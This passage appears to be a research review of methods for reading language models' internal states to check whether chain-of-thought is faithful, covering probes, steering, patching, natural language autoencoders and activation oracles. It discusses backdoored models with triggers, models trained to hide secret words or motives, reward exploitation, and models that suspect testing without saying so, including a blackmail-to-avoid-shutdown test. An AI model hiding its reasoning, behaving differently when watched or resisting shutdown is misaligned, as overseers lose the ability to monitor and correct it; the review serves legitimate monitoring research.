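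The probes predict the result of a hint test, so they inherit the test's weaknesses. In the comparison with GPT-5 nano, the task was to distinguish motivated responses from those where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. A probe could do this by detecting whether the model favoured that option without the hint, or how unsure it was, without detecting rationalisation. The probes had also learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor worked from a description of the task. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour.

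Other labels have the same origin. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the "ground-truth" label for whether a model relied on a hint depends on how much the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer. This is more sensitive than waiting for the answer to switch, but it still measures the model's output. Zaman and Srivastava showed that a trace can fail a hint test and pass others, so a probe trained on one test may be wrong by the standards of another. In their critique of written traces, Barez and colleagues argue that the best way to validate tests on text is to look at the model's activations. If probes trained on the text tests are used to read those activations, the validation is circular.

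Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tried to avoid this circularity by using traces that people had labelled. For one of their two sets of training examples, they gave models the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told them to write a justification. Probes could distinguish these traces from genuine solutions in all seven models tested. But when they applied such probes to the human-labelled traces from two of the models, they found no significant ability to identify the unfaithful ones. A probe that detects rationalisations written on request can therefore fail to detect the kind that people noticed.

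The other set contained answers that the model had changed to match a hint without mentioning it. Probes trained on this set partly transferred to the human labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, they identified unfaithful traces among wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62, averaged over layers, but showed no significant effect among correct answers. A probe given only the question had scored 0.65 on the hint examples, so part of the signal there probably came from problem difficulty. That probe didn't transfer to the human labels, which suggests that the probes trained on traces had detected something beyond difficulty.

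The hint labels were also noisy. When Angdembay and colleagues asked the models the same questions again without a hint, the models answered 59% correctly, so many of the "hint-driven" answers could have come out the same way by chance.

Human labels don't supply the missing ground truth either. The labelers judged the text and probably knew whether each answer was right. In this collection, 69% of the traces they called unfaithful ended in a wrong answer, and labeling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.70. Still, among Llama's wrong answers, scores from a probe trained on the human labels were almost uncorrelated with scores from a language model that read the text, and combining the two worked slightly better than using the language model alone. The probe's scores therefore contained information from the internal states that the language model's scores lacked,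 though nobody yet knows what that information is.

Steering offers a test that depends less on labels. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) pushed models along directions associated with faithfulness and recovered up to 46% of lost monitorability. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that only the largest of three models reliably acknowledged cues more often when steered. They also consider that steering may make the cue more prominent, so that the model relies on it more. The trace would then mention the cue more often because steering had changed the reasoning, and the direction would be weak evidence of whether the original trace was faithful.

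### What a probe study should report

A probe can be useful for detecting misbehaviour without evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects, but a claim about how a model reached its answer needs that evidence. Barez and colleagues' survey describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger, such as a particular year. The researchers took the probe's direction from the difference between the model's internal states after "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The researchers had built the misbehaviour into the models, so they knew when the probe was right.

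The survey recommends standards for probe studies, including simple probes, control tasks, causal tests and repeated runs. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a reading should count as a measurement only if the study reports:

- whether it claims that information is present, that it predicts behaviour, or that the model uses it;
- where the labels came from, how stable they are when the model answers again, and whether a different test agrees with them;
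- accuracy against the chance level for that particular target, and against probes or classifiers that see only the question or the text;
- results with shuffled labels or a control task, and a reason for using anything more complex than a linear probe;
- how well the same kind of probe predicts rival targets at the same positions, especially the next candidate the model will name;
- how far the score moves when a likely nuisance changes and the target stays the same;
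- for a null result, whether the probe trained properly and the weakest planted signal it could recover;
- results across layers, positions, random seeds and new data, with thresholds fixed in advance and failed checks included;
- for any claim about use, an intervention that first passes a check that it can change the output, and then has a larger effect than a random change of the same size.

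## Experiments that separate text, internal states and computation

An intervention can show that a model uses a particular internal state, but not whether that state, the written text or the extra computation improved the answer, because most experiments change all three together, as when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Replacing the trace with filler tokens removes its meaning, but still doesn't show whether a normal trace helps through its wording or through the internal states it produces.

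### Six conditions

Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions, or arms, each of which rules out a different explanation.

| Arm | What the experimenter does | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Leaves the model alone | There is nothing to compare the other arms with |
| Text change | Alters the relevant content of the trace | The text hypothesis goes untested |
| Text control | Adds or alters as much text, without the relevant content | Any effect of the text could come from extra tokens |
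| State change | Alters a chosen internal state | The internal-state hypothesis goes untested |
| State control | Makes a sham change with the same computation | Any effect of the state could be general disturbance |
| Computation alone | Gives the model more computation and targets neither text nor states | The computation hypothesis never gets a serious test |

Wang also asks researchers to record when the model commits to an answer, since accuracy alone may not separate the effects of the text and the internal states. They should say in advance which results would count against the view they prefer.

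Suppose a model solves 50% of problems at baseline and 70% when experimenters add a useful step to its trace. If irrelevant text of the same length gives 52%, then 18 of the 20 points gained depend on what the step says, which favours the text as the explanation. If changing an internal state gives 70% and a sham change gives 51%, that favours internal states. But if extra computation alone gives 68%, it produces most of both gains and is the better explanation.

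When changing the text and changing the internal states both have larger effects than their controls, it is hard to say which matters more. Matching the computation doesn't make the two changes comparable, because no common scale relates the size of a sentence edit to the size of a vector change. An experimenter can make the states look more important by changing them more.

### Wang's results

Wang's own experiments follow this design's logic but compare families of methods instead of the six arms. The text family includes free-form traces, structured scratchpads and written plans. The internal-state family includes several forms of steering, and the computation family includes majority voting, shallow search and choosing among answers with a verifier. Wang picked the best method from each family on validation data and then ran it once on the test data, using Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

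To compare costs, Wang added up six kinds of operation in a budget ledger:

*B* = *α*₁*N*(decoding) + *α*₂*N*(cache) + *α*₃*N*(hooks) + *α*₄*N*(verifier) + *α*₅*N*(tools) + *α*₆*N*(branches)

Each *N* is a count and each *α* is a weight. The counts cover tokens generated, steps that use stored states, operations that read or alter internal states, calls to a verifier, calls to tools, and branches in a search. The budgets in the table are multiples of the compute used for a direct answer. The lead is the winner's margin, in percentage points, over the next-best family at the same budget. The last column gives the lead on problems that Wang generated to fit each setting.

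| Setting | Task set | Winner | Lead | Winner's best budget | Lead on generated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GSM8K-Platinum (grade-school mathematics) | Internal states | 1.9 | 1.25–1.5 | 2.4 |
| Written plan required | HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | Text | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Search-heavy | MATH (harder mathematics) | Computation | 3.4 | 2–2.25 | 3.2 |
| Mixed | HumanEval+ (programming) | None | 0.6 | 1.75 | 0.5 |

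Wang also tested whether the models used these states. On GSM8K-Platinum, disabling the states that seemed to carry the intermediate result lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and patching correct versions into failed attempts raised it by 6.3. On HotpotQA, the corresponding changes were 5.0 and 2.7 points. Wang describes these as differences from a matched sham intervention, but in the model-by-model results for GSM8K-Platinum, the margin over the strongest sham was only 3.0 to 4.1 points.

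Another test compared the effects of corrupting the text and disabling the chosen states. When Wang corrupted the text on GSM8K-Platinum but preserved the states, accuracy fell by an average of 2.0 points. Preserving the text and disabling the states produced a drop 4.9 points larger, which implies a fall of about 6.9 points. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text lowered accuracy by 6.3 points and disabling the states lowered it by about 4.4, so corrupting the text had the larger effect there.

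Internal states did best on one of the four natural task sets, so the conclusion that researchers should study them by default depends on treating grade-school mathematics as the ordinary case. Wang's task design also helped determine which method did best. The HotpotQA runs required a written retrieval plan, and the MATH runs came with a verifier to rank the answers. In the generated arithmetic problems, the "ordinary" version kept the carries inside the network, while the text version made the model write them out for checking. Wang assigned these settings in advance and predicted that the best method would change with them. The results match that prediction, but they provide little evidence about how models reason when nobody has arranged the task to favour one method.

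The leads are also small. On the 500 MATH problems, a 3.4-point lead is 17 problems. At Qwen3-8B's accuracy of 56.8%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent scores would be about 6 points. The margin is smaller when both methods attempt the same problems, but Wang reports no confidence intervals. Wherever there was a winner, it was the same for all three models. No other group appears to have published a replication.

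A budget of 1.25 or 1.5 times that of a direct answer seems too small for an ordinary written trace, since a direct answer may take only a few tokens and a trace takes hundreds. The budgets make sense if processing the prompt carries most of the weight in the ledger, or if the "direct" baseline already includes some working. The paper doesn't list the weights, so a reader can't tell whether the text family could write traces of normal length on GSM8K-Platinum, the task set that matters most for Wang's conclusion.

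### Steering a model into writing

Wang also relies on experiments in which others changed internal states. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that become more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders to split the states of six models into features and compared the two kinds of prompt on 1,000 grade-school problems. They then asked for a direct answer and boosted the chosen features once, as the model generated its first token:

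*a*′ = *a* + *α* × (average size of *a*)

Here *a* is the feature's value before the boost. For Llama-3.1-8B, they changed a single feature, setting *α* to 15. The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
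| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |

The steered models weren't prompted to reason step by step, but they still wrote out steps. Before steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens on one problem were numbers and a dollar sign. After steering, the most likely was "Let", a common start to a worked solution. The paper's earlier title described this as "a latent computational mode", but the current title fits the results better, since steering triggers a written trace. Steering therefore changed the text, internal states and computation together, so the accuracy gains can't show which of them mattered. In Wang's scheme, the experiment lacks a condition with the same amount of writing but no steering.

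Another of their experiments better separates the effects of text, internal states and computation. They suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. On grade-school problems, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the average output grew from 421 to 479 tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%, with somewhat shorter output. The model generated a similar amount of text but gave much worse answers, which is evidence against computation alone explaining its accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include a run that suppresses 25 unrelated features by the same amount, so general disturbance to the model could explain part of the fall. The suppressed model probably also wrote worse steps, so the suppression may have lowered accuracy through the text.

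He and colleagues think the feature marks entry into a reasoning mode. Its activity was higher under step-by-step prompts but unrelated to whether the answer was right, and boosting it had much less effect after the first token. The feature doesn't simply track the step-by-step format, because it was less active when the model restated a problem in steps without solving it.

On GPQA, steering brought little or no improvement for the six models. He and colleagues suggest that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning, but a length limit may explain the result instead. With a step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-4B's outputs on GPQA averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that most hit a limit of about 512. Its accuracy was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could write more than 3,500 tokens, steering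 raised its accuracy on GPQA from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% it reached with a normal trace.

### Patching states from a trace into a direct answer

Steering pushes a model towards reasoning in general, whereas a patch can carry information about a particular problem. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write traces for 1,319 grade-school problems and saved the internal states. They then gave the model the same problem with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with one state from the trace. They repeated this for every token in the trace and about half of the layers.

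Llama got 8.7% of the problems right when it answered directly and 84.6% with a trace. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the 211 where the trace had ended in a wrong answer. In one problem that a patch corrected, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. In the original trace, the model calculated 145% of 200 as 29 and gave a total of 229 fruits. When the researchers patched in the state at the word "find", the model correctly calculated 290 pears and 490 fruits.

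The 99.5% figure counts a problem as recovered if at least one attempt succeeded, typically out of more than 2,000. When the original trace was wrong, 12.6% of patches worked on average. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that a model would solve some of the problems it fails if it tried again. A fair comparison would therefore give the model the same number of ordinary retries.

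On 100 problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 patches that had worked and replaced each with a random vector of the same length, and 20.7% still led to the right answer. The content of the state therefore mattered for most successes. But the random vectors still produced more than 13,000 successes, an average of about 135 per problem. Unless a few easy problems account for nearly all of them, random vectors would also score highly on a measure that requires only one success per problem.

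Most successful patches also seem to have worked by making the model write out a solution. The patched model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer, little better than the 8.7% it got without a patch. States from the first quarter of the trace worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), and states at verbs worked about three times as often as states at the numbers in a calculation. This pattern looks more like the start of a fresh attempt, as in the problem about George's fruit, because late states should have worked best if the patches mainly carried a finished answer.

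A follow-up study achieved much shorter outputs. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested the same models on 25 tasks, most of them multiple-choice or yes-or-no. For each question, they sorted the states in the trace by whether patching them gave the right answer. They averaged the successful states (*c*⁺) and the failed ones (*c*⁻), and combined the two averages:

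*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5 *c*⁻

Before the model answered, they rotated the last state of the direct prompt until it pointed along *d*, without changing its length.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% | 1 |
| Written trace | 69% | 77% | 197 and 245 |
| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% | 19 |
| Rotated towards the failed average | 9% | 16% | 4 and 6 |
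| Rotated towards the task's average direction | 46% | 50% | 8 and 15 |

These results show that one internal state can have a large effect on the answer. They are also evidence against computation as the whole explanation, because the rotated runs used about a tenth of the tokens. But the 85% does not measure how well the model can reason without a trace, because the researchers needed the full trace to build each direction and the correct answer to decide which states had succeeded. On a multiple-choice question, some states may push the model towards A and others towards B. Anyone with the answer key can average the states that favour the right letter, even if the model never worked out which letter was right.

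One way to test this would be to build directions the same way for a wrong option. If those worked just as well, the method would show only that states can steer the model towards an answer, not that they contain a solution. Neither directions averaged over a whole task nor directions that a trained model predicted from the direct prompt improved accuracy. Tasks that require calculation still needed some text. On grade-school problems, Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens after the rotation, compared with 179 in its normal traces.

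### What an intervention can get wrong

An intervention supports a claim about how a model reasons only if the altered model still works roughly as usual. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common methods push states outside the range that the network normally produces. Even a real state may never occur at the position where the experimenter patches it in, and strongly boosting one feature can create a combination that no prompt would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, adds that a patch may carry several correlated pieces of information, and that more than one circuit may produce the same behaviour.

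An unusual state can even produce the expected answer by a route that the model never normally takes. To study this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway contained units of this form:

activity = max(0, *u*·*x* − *b*)

Here *x* is the input to a layer, *u* is a direction, and *b* is a threshold just above the highest value of *u*·*x* on any test prompt. If that highest value is 5.0 and the threshold is 5.2, the unit outputs 0 on every test prompt. An intervention that raises the value to 6.0 makes it output 0.8, which can influence the answer. The researchers could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions had depended on them.

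In one task, the model continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen used a method that searches for the direction whose replacement best flips the answer. In the versions where the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mostly through those pathways. An automatic search for a strong effect can therefore find a shortcut that the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

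On the pronoun task, checking whether an altered state looked normal didn't identify the misleading successes. Distance from the nearest natural state had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading states tended to be closer to normal than the others. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting each neuron in later layers to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons had left their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC on the three larger models dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70.

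How often this happens in unmodified models is less clear. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when the researchers barred the search from using the most obvious directions. These rates exclude pathways that use neurons within their normal ranges but in abnormal combinations.

Researchers can still rule out simple disruption as the explanation for an intervention's effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares how far steering, patching and added noise moved Gemma 3's internal states with how much those states vary naturally. Interventions at the position under study and at the next one moved the states by similar amounts but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. A general disturbance would probably have had similar effects at both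 positions. Given Liu and Chen's results, though, the size of the movement can't show that an intervention changed confidence through the computation the model normally uses.

### Text and states in the same causal chain

Text and internal states affect each other, so even a perfect intervention would not make them separate causes. A written step begins as an internal state, and writing it down discards whatever that state represented beyond the chosen word, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out. The written token affects the answer only by changing later states. Editing the text therefore also changes the states that follow, and changing a state often changes the text the model writes afterward.

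For this reason, there is no general answer to whether the text or the state causes a model's answer, but researchers can ask how a particular piece of information gets from one step to the next. Suppose a model computes that B is 5 and writes "B = 5". Later steps could take the 5 from the written token, or through attention from the earlier states that computed it. If an experimenter changes the token to 7 and leaves the earlier states alone, an answer based on 7 means the model used the text. An answer based on 5 means it recovered the value from those states or worked it out again from the question.

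The result of an intervention can differ from one step to the next. When Zhu, Wang and Sui altered carries in long multiplication, the model followed some of the altered carries but not others. Aswal and colleagues intervened on two models that reason by feeding internal states back into the model. They found that these states influenced behaviour to varying extents, with no clear division between steps the model used and steps it ignored.

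## Translating internal states into sentences, and checking the translation

A probe or a patch tests for something a researcher has already thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method for describing an internal state in English without anyone specifying what to look for. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed version is a few short paragraphs that a person can read.

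### From a state to text and back

The method needs the model under study, called the target, and two modified copies of it. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a state *h* from a single layer of the target, in the slot where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description *z*. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector *R*(*z*). Training brings that vector closer to the original state by reducing the reconstruction error:

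loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The average covers many states and the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original state as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *h̄* is the average state:

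FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A system that always guessed the average state would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Suppose the original states lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from the average state *h̄*, and the rebuilt states lie at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

A fresh copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives a state in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained both copies on these summaries, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while a penalty kept the wording close to the warm start's. Because Claude Opus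 4.5 saw only the text, descriptions in the style of its summaries can recover about a third of the variance even if they contain only what another model would guess from the text.

### What the loss rewards

The loss rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the state, whether or not they are true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished systems for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

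Quoting the target's input is another way to get a low loss. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained one version on 12 neighbouring states at a time, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11 tokens in a row from the text. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. A quotation can therefore be enough to rebuild much of a state, even if it contains nothing about the model's reasoning.

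Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can single out a state and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026) tested this on one publicly released system in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The test compared descriptions by checking which one the system's own reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the real state. The verbalizer's description did better than descriptions of states from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it did better than a copy of itself with one claim changed to something false about the conversation only 60.2% of the time.

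That second figure comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, and any false claims in them would have made the versions harder to distinguish. Still, the judge could barely tell the versions apart even though it could compare each one with the real state, which no human reader can do.

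### Editing a planned rhyme

In one of the main examples in the Anthropic paper, Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times and suggested that the rhyme would end on that word.

To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's state at the line break:

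Δ = *R*(edited) − *R*(original)

*h*′ = *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the steering strength *α* was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was imperfect.

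The experiment shows that steering with the edited direction can change the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was true. The edited text contained "mouse" many times, so the vector might promote that word whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe another experiment that avoids it. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, even though the edit didn't name any number.

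Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice. They object to calling it a belief about the reward, because a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs would respond to the steering in the same way. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Unverbalised evaluation awareness

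A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not write down that suspicion. In one transcript from a blackmail test similar to the one Macar and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

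To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the target model's responses in each transcript and had a language model check the 50 descriptions for signs that the target thought it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed such signs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports these signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations from claude.ai users who had agreed to share their data.

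These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If signs of awareness turned up independently in just 0.6% of descriptions, the rule would flag 26% of transcripts. The low rate on claude.ai shows that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere, but ordinary conversations differ from programming tests in many ways. Anthropic's internal transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, are closer to those tests. The method flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

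Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected it was being tested. The researchers therefore made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion, and checked whether the readings shifted as expected.

| Change | Expected reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use test transcripts instead of real conversations | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, including 7 where the model never voiced suspicion |
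| Steer the model towards or away from the idea that it is in a test | Higher or lower | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to look like real requests | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise |

One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

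Agreement across three different changes is good evidence that the readings track some difference between tests and real use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that encoded only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would have moved in the same direction. The steering result is also partly circular, because the researchers added the test-related direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The descriptions could therefore mention a test because the verbalizer was reading the added vector.

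The results also don't establish how strong the suspicion was or whether it affected behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the readings only to compare conditions. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own text did. Descriptions of fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't express awareness.

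### Confabulated details and other limits

The descriptions often contain invented details, which the researchers call confabulations. In the rhyme example, the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To look for patterns in these errors, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 system on ordinary text, had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from the descriptions, and compared those claims with the text.

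Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

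Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. This is sensible, but they measured the pattern only on claims about the input text. A claim about the model's motives could recur because the verbalizer makes the same mistake on neighbouring tokens, which often have similar states.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list other limits:

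- The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the state doesn't contain.
- Each system reads one layer, and the choice matters. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, autoencoders at a layer just before the midpoint revealed that motive, while those two-thirds of the way through did not.
- Some information may be impossible to express in words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.
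- Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns states into words, but it does so to answer a researcher's question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions in a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant should take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to give the tokens just before or after the ones whose states it had received.

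In tests on models that other researchers had trained to hide a secret word while giving hints about it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. The oracle's training had not included states from such models. But oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate when an answer is uncertain.

Known answers let researchers train an oracle directly for accuracy, whereas the autoencoder's loss does not target accuracy directly. But researchers have such answers only for limited kinds of question, and must hope that the skill carries over to questions about reasoning. An oracle can also use a question's wording to guess the answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewording shifted oracles' scores by up to 10%.

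An oracle may also answer by reconstructing the nearby text and reasoning from that, a problem called text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3-32B mathematics problems that were either complete or lacked a needed fact. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in its reasoning on both versions with the same words but different underlying states. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

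In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think that some poor results come from how researchers score the answers. On a test for whether a model was deferring to the user, an oracle got 50% of yes-or-no answers right because it tended to answer "No", but the relative scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues had also used AUROC on a test of this kind and got only 0.60.

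Bauer and colleagues also found that asking repeatedly helps identify correct answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

### Secrets are easier than causes

Descriptions and oracles have done best on models with a secret that researchers trained into them. In Anthropic's test on such a model, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used a natural language autoencoder. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in under 3%, even when it had other tools for reading internal states.

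Other groups report encouraging results with models trained to hide a word. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's states from those of a version trained to conceal a word. The description of the difference revealed the word for most of the models tested. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three versions of one model, each hiding a different word, and the descriptions named a different word for each version. Text inversion can't explain that result, because the text was identical. Across 12 such models, the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions.

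Explaining ordinary behaviour has proved harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real prompts and ran experiments to find their causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

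Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to a tool that read the model's internal states. Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the feature caused the behaviour.

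The negative result is more striking because three of the four authors also worked on the Anthropic autoencoder paper. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a trained-in secret stands out because it has nothing to do with the prompt, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is already in the prompt and the missing information is how that cause leads to the behaviour. The result covers two open models and tools that only read states. They leave open whether better tools could find the causal link in the same states.

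Anthropic's researchers mainly recommend the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues asked two older Claude models to guess the causes in four such published cases from an account of the behaviour, without the descriptions. For every case, each model's first three guesses included the right cause in at least 6 of 10 attempts. A description may still help researchers choose between hypotheses, but only if it is reliable.

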